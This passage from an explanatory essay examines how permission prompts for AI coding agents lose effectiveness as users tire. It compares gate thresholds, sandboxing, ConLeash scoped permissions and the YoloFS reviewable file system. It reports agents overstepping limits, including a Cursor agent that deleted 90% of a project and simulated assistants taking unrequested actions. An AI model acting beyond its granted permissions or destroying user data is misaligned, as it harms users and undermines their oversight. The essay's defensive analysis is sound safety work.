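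Users looked less careful in a smaller study. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. The participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the exact shares are a poor guide to users in general. But people have more reason to exaggerate how carefully they read prompts than to play it down.

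Some users stop reviewing altogether. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file damage, and problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. In one case, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often skipping review causes harm. Skipping review is common, though. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

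The best measurement comes from the study with paid testers, in which Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures matter for the condition p·q·L > c. If the reviewer in the earlier example catches only three harmful commands in ten, then

p·q·L = 0.001 × 0.3 × 36,000 = 10.8 seconds,

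which is less than the 15 seconds a question takes, so asking no longer pays. The break-even point is q ≈ 0.42, well above anything the testers achieved. With Yan's 8 seconds per question, asking would still pay at q = 0.3, but not at 0.17.

That isn't a reason to allow the command, since requesting a literal version or using a sandbox doesn't depend on the user's attention.

### Do more prompts mean less safety?

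If attention falls fast enough, a stricter gate that asks can let more harm through than a lenient one. The figures from *CARE* show how fast that is. Per 10,000 commands, the default threshold puts 76 dangerous commands in front of the user, and the stricter one puts 97. Let q₁ be the share the user refuses at the default threshold and q₂ the share at the stricter one. The stricter gate stops more harm only if

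97 × q₂ > 76 × q₁, which means q₂ / q₁ > 0.78.

The stricter threshold therefore stops fewer dangerous commands than the default if the roughly 2,100 extra questions reduce the user's attention by more than about 22%. In Anthropic's study, the block rate fell by about 70% in a single session. If the user refused 17% of dangerous commands at the default threshold and 5% at the stricter one, the default would stop about 13 dangerous commands and the stricter threshold about 5.

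That is a real possibility, but the study doesn't establish it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

Yan tested something closer to the opposite claim. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. There were three designs:

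| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who saw the most prompts blocked the most actions. The second row is a particularly good test of whether fewer prompts make people more attentive, because the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user and removed only harmless questions. The people in that group did not refuse more of the seven.

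The rules in the third design settled few decisions in advance. Users chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that these rules prompted them about. The difference between the first and third designs was statistically reliable, but the designs differed in more than the number of prompts, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the third.

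The two studies are compatible. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so Yan's result is weak evidence about a developer's fiftieth prompt of the day. It does suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Anthropic's figures support this, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and fatigue can't explain most of those mistakes. Removing every unnecessary prompt might keep users rejecting 17% of dangerous commands, but improving much on that would also require better prompts.

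### Fewer questions without a weaker default

A designer can reduce the number of questions by expanding the set of programs and syntax the gate recognizes. In the scoring from *CARE*, a read-only program goes from 0.35 to 0 once it is on the list, so the gate can use the stricter threshold without blocking it. Similarly, a gate that can unwrap `sh -c` doesn't have to stop at the wrapper. There may be only a few important gaps, like the two commands behind most of the refusals in Li's replay, and the designer can find them by logging false blocks.

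With a sandbox, the answers to some permission questions no longer matter much, so those questions can be dropped. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The same reduction would leave about 380 of the 2,384 questions at the stricter threshold, not far above the 256 at the default.

Grants narrower than "Always Allow" still let one approval cover several later requests. "Always Allow" often permits far more than the user had in mind, and Wang and colleagues note that such permissions only widen, with no mechanism to narrow them.

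Li and colleagues built an alternative called ConLeash for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. ConLeash describes each call by four properties: where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does (such as reading or deleting). A new call runs without a prompt if all four properties fall within the limits of an earlier approval. Otherwise, the user can approve only that call or choose a wider limit, such as the file's folder or the whole source directory.

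In an experiment, 16 people each used both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. With ConLeash, 41.9% of calls ran under an earlier permission without a new prompt. People may have used these permissions more readily than Yan's participants used "allow" because they were deciding about a concrete request, not a whole category in advance.

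ConLeash relies on a language model to describe each call, so a wrong description could put a call inside a limit it exceeds. The approach also can't determine whether `$EDITOR notes.txt` falls within a limit, since nobody knows what the call does. It helps with unclear commands indirectly, by removing questions about clear ones so the user has more attention left for the rest.

Improving approval prompts mostly means showing what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues describe a case where the user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a shell script with an `if` statement, an error message, a `sed` command and a search, and the user has to read all of it to find out that only one word will change. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) offers some support for clearer prompts. Language models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks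 when the prompt came from the actual call and 30% when the agent described the call, though they also refused 16% of harmless near misses. The study included no people.

The gate can't show the effects of an unclear command in advance, but YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, can show them afterwards. It lets the command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files, then lists what the command created, changed or deleted. The user then applies or discards the changes. This works for both `$EDITOR notes.txt` and `npm test` because the file system records what the program did, regardless of how the command was written.

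On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less often. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed separate until the user reviewed them.

Some actions need review before they happen. Discarding a program's file changes at the end doesn't help if the program has already read a secret key. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before a program opens a protected file, and the prompt names the file and the operation. A tired user can still answer "Read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`?", and the gate can show this prompt without interpreting the command.
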